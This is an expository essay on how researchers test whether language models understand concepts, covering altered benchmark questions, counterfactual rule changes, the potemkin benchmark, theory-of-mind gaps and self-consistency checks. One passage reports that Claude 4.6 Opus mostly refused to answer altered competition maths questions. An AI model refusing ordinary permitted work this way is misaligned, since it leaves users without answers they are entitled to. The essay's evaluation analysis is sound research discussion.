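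Another way to alter a multiple-choice question is to replace the right option with "none of the other answers". A model that has learned to associate the question with a familiar answer can no longer find that answer in the list. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this change to 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models did worse on the altered questions. The drop ranged from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, to about 38 for Llama 3.3.

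A 38-point drop is too large to be due to chance, but the new option also changes the task. Medical exams usually ask for the best answer, which a student can find by comparing the options. To choose "none of the other answers", the student has to be confident that every other option is wrong. A model that can name the right treatment may still choose the closest option listed.

### Changing the rules

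Changing the names and numbers in a question can't show whether a model has learned a general method or one that works only in familiar conditions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks, including arithmetic, chess and programming.

In one task, models added two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 = 62. In base nine, each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 5 gives a 3 with 1 to carry, and the answer is 63. Someone who understands carrying needs to change only the number at which they carry.

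When it reasoned step by step, GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, got 98% of 1,000 sums right in base ten but only 39% in base nine. Its accuracy at working out what a program would do also fell, from 74% to 25%, when list positions were numbered from one instead of zero. When asked whether a series of opening chess moves was legal, it got 88% right in normal chess and 54%, close to chance, when the knights and bishops had swapped places.

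To check whether the models had understood the new rules, Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions. For example, they asked which number comes next in base nine, and GPT-4 got 90% of these right. It had therefore usually identified the base correctly, even though it got most of the sums wrong. It also did better in bases eight and sixteen, which are common in computing, than in bases nine and eleven, which are closer to ten. This suggests that familiarity mattered more than similarity to base ten.

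But GPT-4 had learned more than a list of sums. Guessing would almost never give the right answer to a base-nine sum, so getting 39% right shows some ability to adapt the method. When the researchers put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 88%. Models that did well under the normal rules also tended to do well under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can occur together, and that the standard tests are still informative.

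Altering familiar material can also reveal behavior that depends on a model having read about the experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. When the prompt named the experiment and told the model to be agreeable, Llama 3.3 went along with the group 46% of the time. Replacing the lines with strings of invented symbols reduced its conformity rate to 4%. The same change reduced the rate for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, only from 97% to 86%. When the prompt neither named the experiment nor asked for agreeableness, the models almost never conformed. Testing only the famous version would have understated the difference between the two models.

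### What an edit changes

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, distinguish edits that preserve a concept from edits that change it. Suppose a model is asked whether a poem is a haiku. Moving the haiku's setting from a garden to a railway station while keeping its syllable counts preserves the concept, so the model should still answer "yes". Adding a syllable to the middle line changes the correct answer to "no". A tester needs both kinds of edit, because a model that answers "yes" to every poem would pass a test made up only of edits that preserve the concept.

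When a test changes a rule, the tester checks whether the model's answer changes as the new rule requires. For example, a sum may have a different answer in base nine than in base ten, although the method of carrying is the same. Kim and Kim point out that a harder version of a task can lower a model's score even though the model is still using the right concept. It can also be hard to tell whether an edit changed only what the tester intended.

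Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to school maths problems, but it can be hard to tell whether a model that uses such a clause has made a mistake. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the altered version mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five, which is clearly a mistake because small kiwis still count towards the total. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The answer key ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think it matters. School problems rarely contain useless information, so learning to use every number in them is a sensible habit as well as a shortcut.

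Changing the numbers in a problem can also make the arithmetic harder. The altered GSM8K problems had more three-digit answers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested two of the models on plain sums of this size, and both rarely made mistakes, so harder arithmetic probably didn't cause the drop. Wu and colleagues didn't have an equally good check for every task. For example, a musician asked to find a note in a well-known melody in an unfamiliar key may first recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step.

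Testing people on the same edits would help separate these explanations. Suppose a model's score falls from 95% to 75% after an edit. If the score of people who understand the concept falls from 95% to 80%, most of the model's drop may come from added difficulty. If their score stays at 95%, the tester has better grounds for suspecting a shortcut or memorised answers. The comparison is only a guide, because the same edit may be harder for a model than for a person.

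### Altered questions and newer models

Models released since these studies handle superficial changes much better, though not every kind. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) still found that every model it tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems, graded by how much they changed the text. The stronger of the four models tested, which included OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, held up well when the problems had new wording, spelling mistakes or a different layout.

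All four models failed when a problem came with instructions that conflicted with it, such as an order to ignore part of the text. They also failed when a problem depended on something impossible, calculating an answer instead of pointing this out. Golsefid counted a model as failing once its accuracy dropped below 80% of its score on the original problems. These weaknesses aren't necessarily failures of arithmetic, because a model that follows an order to use the wrong operation may still be able to identify the right one.

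*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used much harder questions, from the American mathematics competition AIME, and altered them in 13 ways. According to Golsefid, the changes included ciphers and reversed text. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models lost far more, and some scored zero on certain alterations. If their scores fell because they couldn't decode the text, the drop is weak evidence about their mathematical ability. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but a review of its answers found that it had mostly refused to answer the altered questions. A tester who looked only at the score would have mistaken these refusals for mathematical errors.

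The scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only slightly, so these models probably don't depend on the exact wording of competition problems. They might still do worse under changed rules, which Wu and colleagues tested with GPT-4. Those results don't show how models released three years later would do.

### Evidence that models do more than memorize

In some tasks, relying on memorized text hurts a model's performance. Zimmerman and colleagues designed their invented languages so that a model following ordinary patterns of English would give the wrong answer. They were testing a strong version of the claim that language models are stochastic parrots. This version holds that simple patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything the models write.

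In one set of tasks, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for an ordinary English story, those pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in a typical answer. When they described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the figure rose to 57%. Both prompts contained the pairs, so their presence alone can't explain the difference.

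The translation tasks were harder. One used numbers and punctuation marks in place of words and had about 17 rules, including rules for tense, possession and word order. The correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen3, when allowed to reason first, sometimes matched the answer key exactly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity of its answers to the key was 0.65. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

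This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only reuse familiar word sequences. Zimmerman and colleagues call it an existence proof. It shows that some models can follow some unfamiliar rules, but not that they do so reliably or understand the rules as people do. The prompt also supplied every rule, and a model that can apply a new rule from a prompt may still lack the concept of a haiku, or have it but rely on a shortcut when a test allows one.

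When a model proves a statement that mathematicians had been unable to settle, it can't be repeating a published proof. Shortcuts aren't a plausible explanation either if a computer program checks the proof. The program examines every step, so a lucky guess at the conclusion would fail, though it could pass a multiple-choice test that checks only the final answer.

The methods in a model's proof can still come from its training data, or the main idea can come from a mathematician who prompts it. But the model has to use the relevant concepts correctly to turn that idea into a complete proof.

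Successful proofs also don't show how often a model succeeds, because a system that makes many attempts can discard the failures. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 open problems and it solves 90. Anyone who saw only those 90 proofs would overestimate the model's success rate, which is 9%. Failing on the other 910 wouldn't show that the model lacked the concepts involved, because mathematicians who have those concepts had also failed to solve them. The successes are evidence only about the concepts that the 90 proofs required.

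## Comparing what a model can define with what it can do

A tester who has ruled out shortcuts and memorized answers on one task still doesn't know whether the model can use the concept on other tasks. One natural test is to compare how well the model explains a concept with how well it applies it. Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign of understanding, because people who can say exactly what a haiku is can usually recognize one. Mancoridis and colleagues worked out when that inference is justified for language models and built a benchmark to check whether it holds.

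### Keystones and potemkins

Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can have, and M the set that language models can have.

A keystone is a minimal set S of strings such that

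if f is in H and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Anyone who judges every string in the keystone correctly has the right interpretation of the whole concept. The keystone is "minimal" because removing any string would destroy this guarantee. Small keystones exist because human misunderstandings are predictable. For example, someone who thinks that haiku have lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

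Suppose people misunderstand what a haiku is in only two ways. The table shows how they would judge four strings, along with the correct judgments and those of an imaginary model.

| | "Haiku have lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | Rain poem (5-7-5) | Rain poem with "the old dog lifts her head to hear" (5-8-5) | A sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
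| Person who accepts any three-line poem | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model that knows the definition but counts lines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The definition is a keystone by itself, and so is the 5-8-5 poem, because both people who misunderstand the concept get each of them wrong. The original rain poem isn't a keystone, because the person who accepts any three-line poem also gets it right.

The model judges the definition correctly but accepts the 5-8-5 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call a string like this poem a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, facades that gave an illusion of substance. A tester who had used the poem as the keystone would have caught this model's error, but a test using only that poem would have passed a model that rejects everything. One of the two questions is enough for testing people, but a tester who doesn't know how models go wrong should ask both.

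Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are valid tests for models if M = H. In that case, any interpretation a model has is one that a person could have, so a model that gets the keystone right must have f\*. But M only needs to be a subset of H, because misreadings that only people have don't make the test less valid for models. Models can even have misreadings that no person has, as long as each one leads to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. A model that treats haiku as nine-line poems would fail when asked to define a haiku, even if no person has ever made this mistake.

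A keystone S can test a model's understanding only if every wrong interpretation in M disagrees with f\* on at least one string in S. Some keystones can meet this condition when others don't, so a potemkin proves only that one particular keystone is inadequate for models. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude more broadly that high potemkin rates invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. Whether that follows depends on whether those benchmarks contain other questions that would expose the misreading.

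The theory also doesn't allow for occasional mistakes. A person who knows the rule but miscounts one line in a hundred doesn't, strictly speaking, have f\*. People and models both make such mistakes, so in practice a single potemkin means little, and the useful measure is how often potemkins occur.

### Testing definitions against use

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone. The models gave correct definitions in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). When a definition was correct, the researchers checked whether the model could use the concept in three ways.

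In the classification task, the models classified five examples and five non-examples of each concept in literature and game theory. For the biases, they judged whether people posting on Reddit showed them. In the generation task, models had to meet extra conditions, such as writing a haiku about friendship that includes the word "shield", or describing a situation that shows two biases but not a third. In the editing task, models filled gaps in literary examples, changed games so that they became or stopped being instances of a concept, and added a line to a Reddit post to make a bias appear or disappear.

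In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it answered correctly that they don't. It also defined the haiku correctly but failed to complete one whose first line contained only its final word, "man".

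The potemkin rate is the share of questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. Across all seven models, the published rates are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

The models got about 28% of the classification questions wrong, not 55%. Their potemkin rate was 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on these yes-or-no questions, so that 1 corresponds to guessing. Subtracting this rate from 1 gives their chance-corrected score, 0.45. The conference version of the paper prints an overall rate of 0.44, but this must be a misprint, since no model had a rate below 0.47.

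The researchers doubled only the classification rates, so the models did get 40% of the generating and editing tasks wrong. Some critics have halved those two rates as well, to 20%, but the detailed results rule this out. Each model generated one example for each of the nine game theory concepts, and GPT-4o's potemkin rate there was 0.78, which is 7 out of 9. If that rate had been doubled, GPT-4o would have made three and a half errors. Similarly, its rate of 0.25 for editing literary examples is 3 out of 12, and half of that would be one and a half errors.

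These overall figures combine subjects with very different results. The next table gives the share of wrong answers, averaged across the seven models and without the doubling.

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at classifying in game theory but worst at generating. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to generate a game. This may be partly because the tasks set extra conditions. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. To generate an example, a model had to write a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. An economist who understands the concept might need several attempts to do this.

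The results for the biases showed the opposite pattern. A model can choose an obvious case when it writes its own example, but it has to judge whichever Reddit posts it is given. The overall rate for editing mostly reflects one subject, because 630 of the 791 edits were to games. If the three subjects counted equally, the rate would be about 35%.

### Objections to the benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues describe potemkins as combinations of answers that no human would give, but they didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. To answer the concern that the tasks might be too hard for anyone, they point to errors that people who understand the concept wouldn't make. In one case, a model correctly defined a slant rhyme as words that sound similar but don't fully rhyme, then gave "glow" and "leather" as an example.

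Few people would make that mistake, but the researchers picked the examples to illustrate their point, so the examples can't show whether people who define the concepts correctly would get 2% of the answers wrong or 20%. Some examples are also less clear than the slant rhyme. In one, a model had to add a line to a Reddit post to show the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice you. The model wrote that the writer of the post felt everyone was watching them but knew this probably wasn't true. The paper counts this as a failure, perhaps because the writer doubts the feeling, but a competent psychologist could disagree.

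Disputed labels can't explain the whole gap. Even with the biases excluded, the models misclassified about a quarter of the examples of concepts they had defined correctly. Games can also be checked mechanically, so people are less likely to disagree about what counts as a Nash equilibrium than about whether a stranger is cynical.

Another objection is that people can recite definitions they can't use. Students regularly memorize a formula for an exam and then fail to recognize a problem that calls for it. A student who can recite the definition of a haiku but accepts any three-line poem would have the same row in the table above as the imaginary model. That row would belong to H, and the definition would no longer be a keystone, although the 5-8-5 poem would still be one. The model would be making errors that people also make, and the tester would have chosen the wrong keystone.

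Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one correct definition may not be enough to show understanding. Their example is a student who can state the quadratic formula, but whom we might not trust to understand it until we had seen them apply it a few times. So the researchers simulated keystones made up of a correct definition and k correct classifications, and counted a model as understanding a concept if it then got ten more classifications right. Excluding models that did no better than chance, the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added.

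They describe the gain as modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. If a model gets each question right with probability a, and its errors are independent, it passes with probability a¹⁰. A share of 0.19 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 85% per question, and 0.40 to about 91%. A person who was right 95% of the time would pass on only 60% of concepts. So the models did use concepts more reliably when they had passed the larger keystones. But a model that had given the definition and four correct classifications was still more likely than not to make a mistake in the next ten.

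The benchmark gives good evidence that correct definitions were a poor guide to how well these seven models could use a concept, but much weaker evidence that their misunderstandings were unlike human ones. The paper also supports its results with automated procedures in which a model grades its own answers. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on newer models, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

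### Physics concepts drawn on a grid

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) includes a comparison with humans. It introduces PhysiCo, a test of 52 high school physics concepts, such as gravity, buoyancy and the reflection of light. Like the potemkin benchmark, PhysiCo compares how well models describe a concept with how well they do on a task that requires more than a description.

In one of the verbal tasks, a model reads the Wikipedia definition of a concept and chooses its name from four options. The researchers hid the name, its synonyms and other words that would give it away, so the definition of gravity doesn't mention Isaac Newton. GPT-3.5 got 97% right and GPT-4 got 95%. The models also wrote their own descriptions with examples, and human graders found no factual errors in the descriptions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.

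The harder task uses pairs of colored grids. The change from the first grid to the second illustrates a concept. For gravity, the pair might show an object falling to the ground, a body in orbit or the curved path of a thrown ball. The model sees three pairs and chooses which of four concepts they illustrate. The best models tested, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, scored about 40 percentage points lower than people.

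The human scores show that the grids aren't simply too hard or too vague. The researchers also checked whether the models' descriptions had left out the aspects of each concept that the grids illustrate. GPT-4's descriptions covered 90% of them, and it usually gave the rest when asked for more properties or examples. So the models could describe most of what they failed to recognize in the grids.

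However, a model also has to read a grid, work out what changed and see the change as a picture of something physical. A physicist who heard the color of every cell read aloud might do badly too. The researchers argue that the unfamiliar format wasn't the problem, because giving the models example grid questions or training them on such questions helped very little. This shows that a little practice doesn't remove the difficulty, but it leaves open whether the difficulty lies in physics or in seeing shapes in a grid. In Mitchell's ConceptARC experiments, the difficulty sometimes lay in seeing the grid.

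To separate these two failures, the tester could add a control that asks the models to describe what happens in each pair of grids without mentioning physics. If a model reports that a colored block moves down until it reaches the bottom row, but still doesn't choose gravity, it has failed to connect the concept with the picture. A model that can't describe the movement has failed at an earlier step, before it could apply the concept.

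### Judging definitions of software terms

The potemkin benchmark treats defining a concept as the easy part. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) and several other recent studies also start from knowledge that models can state correctly. But a model that can write a good definition may still judge definitions poorly.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested this with 4,618 definitions from an international standard that defines technical terms. They made a false version of each definition, usually by deleting a phrase and otherwise by replacing words with related ones. For example, they changed the definition of an ontology from a structure of "terms" to a structure of "relation". They then asked six models whether each definition was correct.

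The researchers expected the models to accept nearly all the correct definitions, which were probably in their training data, and to miss many of the subtle errors. The results were the opposite for all but one model. The table shows five of the six models, and its last column gives the chance-corrected score on an equal mix of correct and false definitions.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Corrected score |
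|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reasoning) | 75% | 63% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 94% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 33% | 96% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 92% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 16% | 96% | 0.13 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 rejected most definitions, whether they were true or false. A tester who used only false definitions would therefore have concluded that it was an expert, although a program that always answered "false" would have rejected every one of them.

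The models' explanations suggest that they rejected correct definitions for different reasons. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 of these explanations from each model. Most models usually invented a fault, but 62% of the explanations from GPT-5.2 with reasoning were accurate criticisms that applied too strict a standard. If those rejections counted as correct answers, GPT-5.2's acceptance rate would rise from 33% to about 75%, the same as Opus's.

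The answer key is also debatable in places, because leaving a phrase out of a definition can make it less precise without making it wrong. The standard defines "conversational" as describing a system in which the interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialogue. The version marked false omits "between the user and the system", and all the models accepted it, as many programmers might. Opus rejected 83% of the definitions with substituted words but only 48% of those with missing phrases, so its score depends heavily on how strict the key is.

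The wording of the question may matter even more. The prompt printed in the paper has a place for the definition but none for the term. If the models didn't see the term "hyperparameter", they couldn't tell whether "variable used to define the structure of a neural network" was a correct definition of it, so rejecting the definition would be a reasonable response to an unclear question.

The study shows that a model's ability to write definitions can differ from its ability to judge them, though it didn't test whether the models could use the terms. A tester who uses definitions as a keystone should therefore say which of the two the model had to do. One of Opus's errors also shows that a model can state a fact without using it. In demand paging, a computer moves data from a disk to its main memory only when it needs them. Ejaz and colleagues deleted the words "to main storage" from the definition.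 Opus accepted the incomplete version, even though its own explanation described the data moving into main memory.

### An ability that is missing or one that isn't applied

A model that defines a concept correctly and then misuses it may lack an ability needed to use the concept, or it may have that ability and fail to apply it to the question. Saxena and colleagues tried to tell these two cases apart in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel and to predict what they will do.

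One of their four tests, SimpleToM, consists of two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something, such as a hidden defect in a food item. The model answers three questions about each story: whether the character knows about this, what the character will do, and whether that behavior is reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recognized the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly 26.2% of the time. Reporting only the average of the three scores, 51.5%, would have hidden both the model's near-perfect recognition and its failure to use what it recognized.

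Each question has two options, so guessing would give 50%. The model scored 28.9%, so it usually chose the wrong answer. It may have predicted what someone who knew about the defect would do, since Saxena and colleagues found that some errors in their tests came from models relying on facts that the character didn't have.

A reminder about the character's mental state raised the score for behavior to 63.2%. A reminder shouldn't have helped a model that couldn't connect beliefs with behavior at all, so the result seems to favor the explanation that the model has this ability but doesn't apply it. Saxena and colleagues caution that improvement with help doesn't prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and that continued failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because another kind of help might work.

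The scores also need to be interpreted with caution. After correction for chance, the model's score rose from −0.42 to 0.26, a large gain that still left it far from reliable. More than half of that gain only brought the model up to the level of guessing. Because it started so far below chance, reversing every answer would have made 71.1% of them correct, more than the reminder did. A reminder that merely made the model switch to the other option could therefore appear to have recovered an ability.

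A tester could check whether a model has only learned to switch answers by adding stories in which the character knows about the defect. Such a model would get these stories wrong, while a model that connects the character's knowledge with their behavior should predict that the character will avoid the food.

Another result suggests that some of the help worked by steering the model toward particular answers. When the researchers showed Llama one solved question from a related story, its score for predicting behavior rose to 66.0%, but its score for judging behavior fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had helped Llama apply a general understanding of other minds, both scores should have risen.

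Supplying the missing information was not enough on another test, DynToM, which follows characters whose beliefs and feelings change over time. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct mental states, so the models no longer had to work them out. Qwen-2.5-7B still got only 42% of the answers right, Llama 22%, and GPT-oss-20B 14.5%. GPT-oss-20B's score is about what guessing would give with seven or eight options. The models' main difficulty here was probably reasoning about how the states were related, though presenting the table better might have helped.

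All three models are small, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, so the size of the gap can't be assumed to carry over to the leading models. The method can. A tester gives a model one piece of help at a time and sees which piece removes the errors. Suppose that a model defines the haiku correctly but often misclassifies poems:

- If restating the syllable rule in the question fixes the errors, the model knew the rule but wasn't using it.
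- If it also needs an instruction to count each line before answering, it wasn't carrying out the steps that the rule requires.
- If it succeeds only when the question gives the syllable counts, its problem is with counting, and the errors say little about whether it has the concept of a haiku.
- If it fails even then, it can't compare three numbers with a rule it has just read, and a correct definition is very weak evidence that it has the concept.

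The order matters because each piece of help does part of the task for the model. Once the question includes the syllable counts, a correct answer no longer shows that the model can classify a poem without them.

### Whether newer models still have the gap

*KLEAR* (2026) used this method on a larger scale, with questions in Korean. It kept the knowledge needed for a set of questions the same but made it harder to apply. None of the eight models did better at the highest level of application than at the level below. When given the relevant knowledge, all but one model scored between 83% and 100% at the lower level, but scores at the highest level were between 63% and 94%. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised scores at the highest level by a further 3 to 15 points.

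Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in application, but scores varied. At the higher level, the best model got 94% right once it had the knowledge, leaving only a small gap for application to explain. The questions cover knowledge in general, including single facts, so they don't directly measure the use of concepts.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) studied competition between sellers who choose where to locate their shops, and compared two generations of small OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy about 30% of the time but never carried it out. GPT-5-mini described it 37% of the time and carried it out 18.5% of the time. When the prompt separated describing the strategy from carrying it out, GPT-5-mini did each 25.9% of the time, and the paper describes the gap as fully closed.

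But the same table lists a remaining gap of 14.8%. The figures are consistent if this gap counts the tasks on which GPT-5-mini described the right strategy but failed to carry it out. The model would then have made up for those failures by succeeding on other tasks whose strategy it had described wrongly. The two averages can therefore be equal even when a model's explanations and actions don't match on individual tasks. The potemkin rate avoids this problem because it counts errors only on concepts that the model has defined correctly.

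The most favorable evidence comes from *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which tested models playing the video game Minecraft. It found that the gap in applying knowledge was shrinking rapidly for leading models, and that their larger weakness was now in identifying what they needed to find out. Most concept tests can't detect that weakness because the question names the concept. A model that always answers "Is this a haiku?" correctly may still not notice, while editing a magazine, that a poem printed under the heading "Haiku" has one syllable too many.

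## Checking a model against itself when there is no answer key

To compare what a model can define with what it can do, people still have to decide which answers are right. At the rates assumed earlier, labeling examples costs $24,000 for 32 concepts and would cost $375,000 for 500. It is cheaper to compare the model's answers with each other. If a model writes a poem when asked for a haiku and later says that the poem isn't a haiku, it has probably made a mistake, and the tester can see this without knowing which answer is wrong. Self-consistency is agreement between a model's separate answers about the same concept, whether or not they are correct.

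Software engineers use the same idea when nobody knows what a program's output should be. Shuffling a list of numbers shouldn't change their average, for example, so a program that gives a different average after shuffling must contain an error.

### Earlier consistency tests

The simplest check is to reword a question and see whether the answer changes, as Yanai Elazar and colleagues did with factual statements in 2021. Rewording hardly changes some newer models' answers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with people on questions about values. People gave the same answer to different wordings about 85% of the time, a model called Scout about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. Perfect consistency therefore doesn't show that a model answers like a person, and on these questions it no longer distinguishes most models from each other.

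Another test compares a model's answers with its judgments when asked to check them. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often models' answers and judgments agree. A model could get a perfect score by approving everything it had written, so they sometimes asked it for a wrong answer, or had it choose between its own answer and an alternative in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, ranging from 52% to 95% across tasks.

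Li and colleagues then trained an open model, Alpaca-30B, without labels, using only the answers it had generated and judged consistently. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, while the quality of its answers improved by 16% and the accuracy of its checking by 6.3%. Training can thus make a model much more consistent without making it much more accurate.

Open-ended tasks need a more careful definition of consistency. There are so many possible haiku that a model must give each one a tiny probability, even if it would accept them all. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) therefore defines a consistent model as one that can divide its probability among many answers but gives none to an answer it would reject.

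A third test is to ask about a statement in reverse. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed when asked about B, a failure they called the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on the sentence "The composer of the Lantern Symphony is Ada Holt" may name the composer correctly but be unable to answer what Ada Holt composed.

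*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that most language models learn to predict text from left to right. The training sentence therefore teaches the model to produce "Ada Holt" after the symphony's name, but not to produce the symphony's name after "Ada Holt". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained only on forward statements does not favor the right answer to the reverse question, and proposes a remedy.

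A model may pass in both directions without drawing on the same knowledge for each. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse. The methods worked only when they explicitly trained the model to produce the missing half of the statement, and the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. The reversal curse concerns single facts, but concepts raise the same problem. A model could learn to write haiku and to recognize them without using one rule for both.

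### Judging its own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues used self-consistency to investigate why models misuse concepts that they can define. A model might have a stable but slightly wrong idea of a concept, or it might apply conflicting ideas on different occasions. The researchers asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each of their 32 concepts, which came to 2,880 texts. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an example of the concept. The incoherence score is

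incoherence = 2 × (share of texts on which the model's judgment contradicts what it set out to write)

With the doubling, a model that judges at random scores 1. A model that always answers "yes" also scores 1, because half of the texts are meant to be non-examples.

The average score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves on 11% of the texts. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance.

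Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That is plausible for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on only 2% of its own texts while misclassifying almost a quarter of the labeled examples of concepts it had defined correctly, so its errors look more like stable misconceptions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the examples a model writes for itself may be more obvious than those in a labeled set.

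A contradiction also doesn't show which step went wrong. GPT-4o failed to complete an ABAB rhyme but correctly said afterwards that the words didn't rhyme. This would count towards the incoherence score as a conflict about rhyme, but the model may just have trouble planning a line that ends in the right sound.

### Grading its own answers

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a procedure that works with any subject. It starts with a question from MMLU, so it needs an answer key at the beginning but not afterwards:

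1. The model answers the MMLU question. If the answer is right, the procedure continues.
2. The model writes five more questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each of them, and also rewrites its answers to contain a subtle error.
4. In a separate prompt, it grades the answers. It should accept the originals and reject the versions with errors.

In a published example, a model was asked about someone who says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the speaker and listener would be third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. The mistake was in the grading, because the two share great-great-grandparents and so are third cousins.

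Across the nine models, the grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues double this figure, as they did for incoherence, and report a potemkin rate of 0.62, which they describe as a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and they count either error as misunderstanding the concept. If the model accepts its own wrong answer, the procedure misses the error, so the true rate could be higher.

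This argument works only if every disagreement comes from a misunderstanding, but some have other causes. The question may be ambiguous. For example, if a model generates a question about a haiku containing the word "fire", it may count the word as one syllable when answering and two when grading, and both counts are defensible. The researchers checked whether the questions concerned the right concept, but nobody checked all the questions for ambiguity.

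The grading instructions can cause disagreements too. They require the model to accept an answer only if its reasoning is completely correct, so a careless remark in an otherwise sound explanation could lead to a rejection. When the model alters an answer to make it wrong, it may fail to introduce a real error, or it may later overlook one it deliberately made subtle. A teacher who misses a small slip in a student's work doesn't necessarily misunderstand the subject. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of 28 graders of computing work who shared a marking scheme but were inconsistent even when regrading the same work.

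Even if every disagreement did come from a misunderstanding, 31% would not be the share of questions that the models answer wrongly. Each question gives a model two chances to make a mistake, one in answering and one in grading. If both steps go wrong independently with probability e, exactly one of them goes wrong with probability

2e(1 − e)

This equals 0.31 when e is about 0.19. A model could therefore produce the average result while answering 81% of its questions correctly.

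A potemkin rate of 0.62 means that models disagree with themselves 62% as often as they would if grading were random, which is 31% of the time. The doubling makes it easier to misread the rate as the share of questions that models misunderstand. The lower-bound argument is based on actual disagreements, so any claim about how often they occur has to use the 31%.

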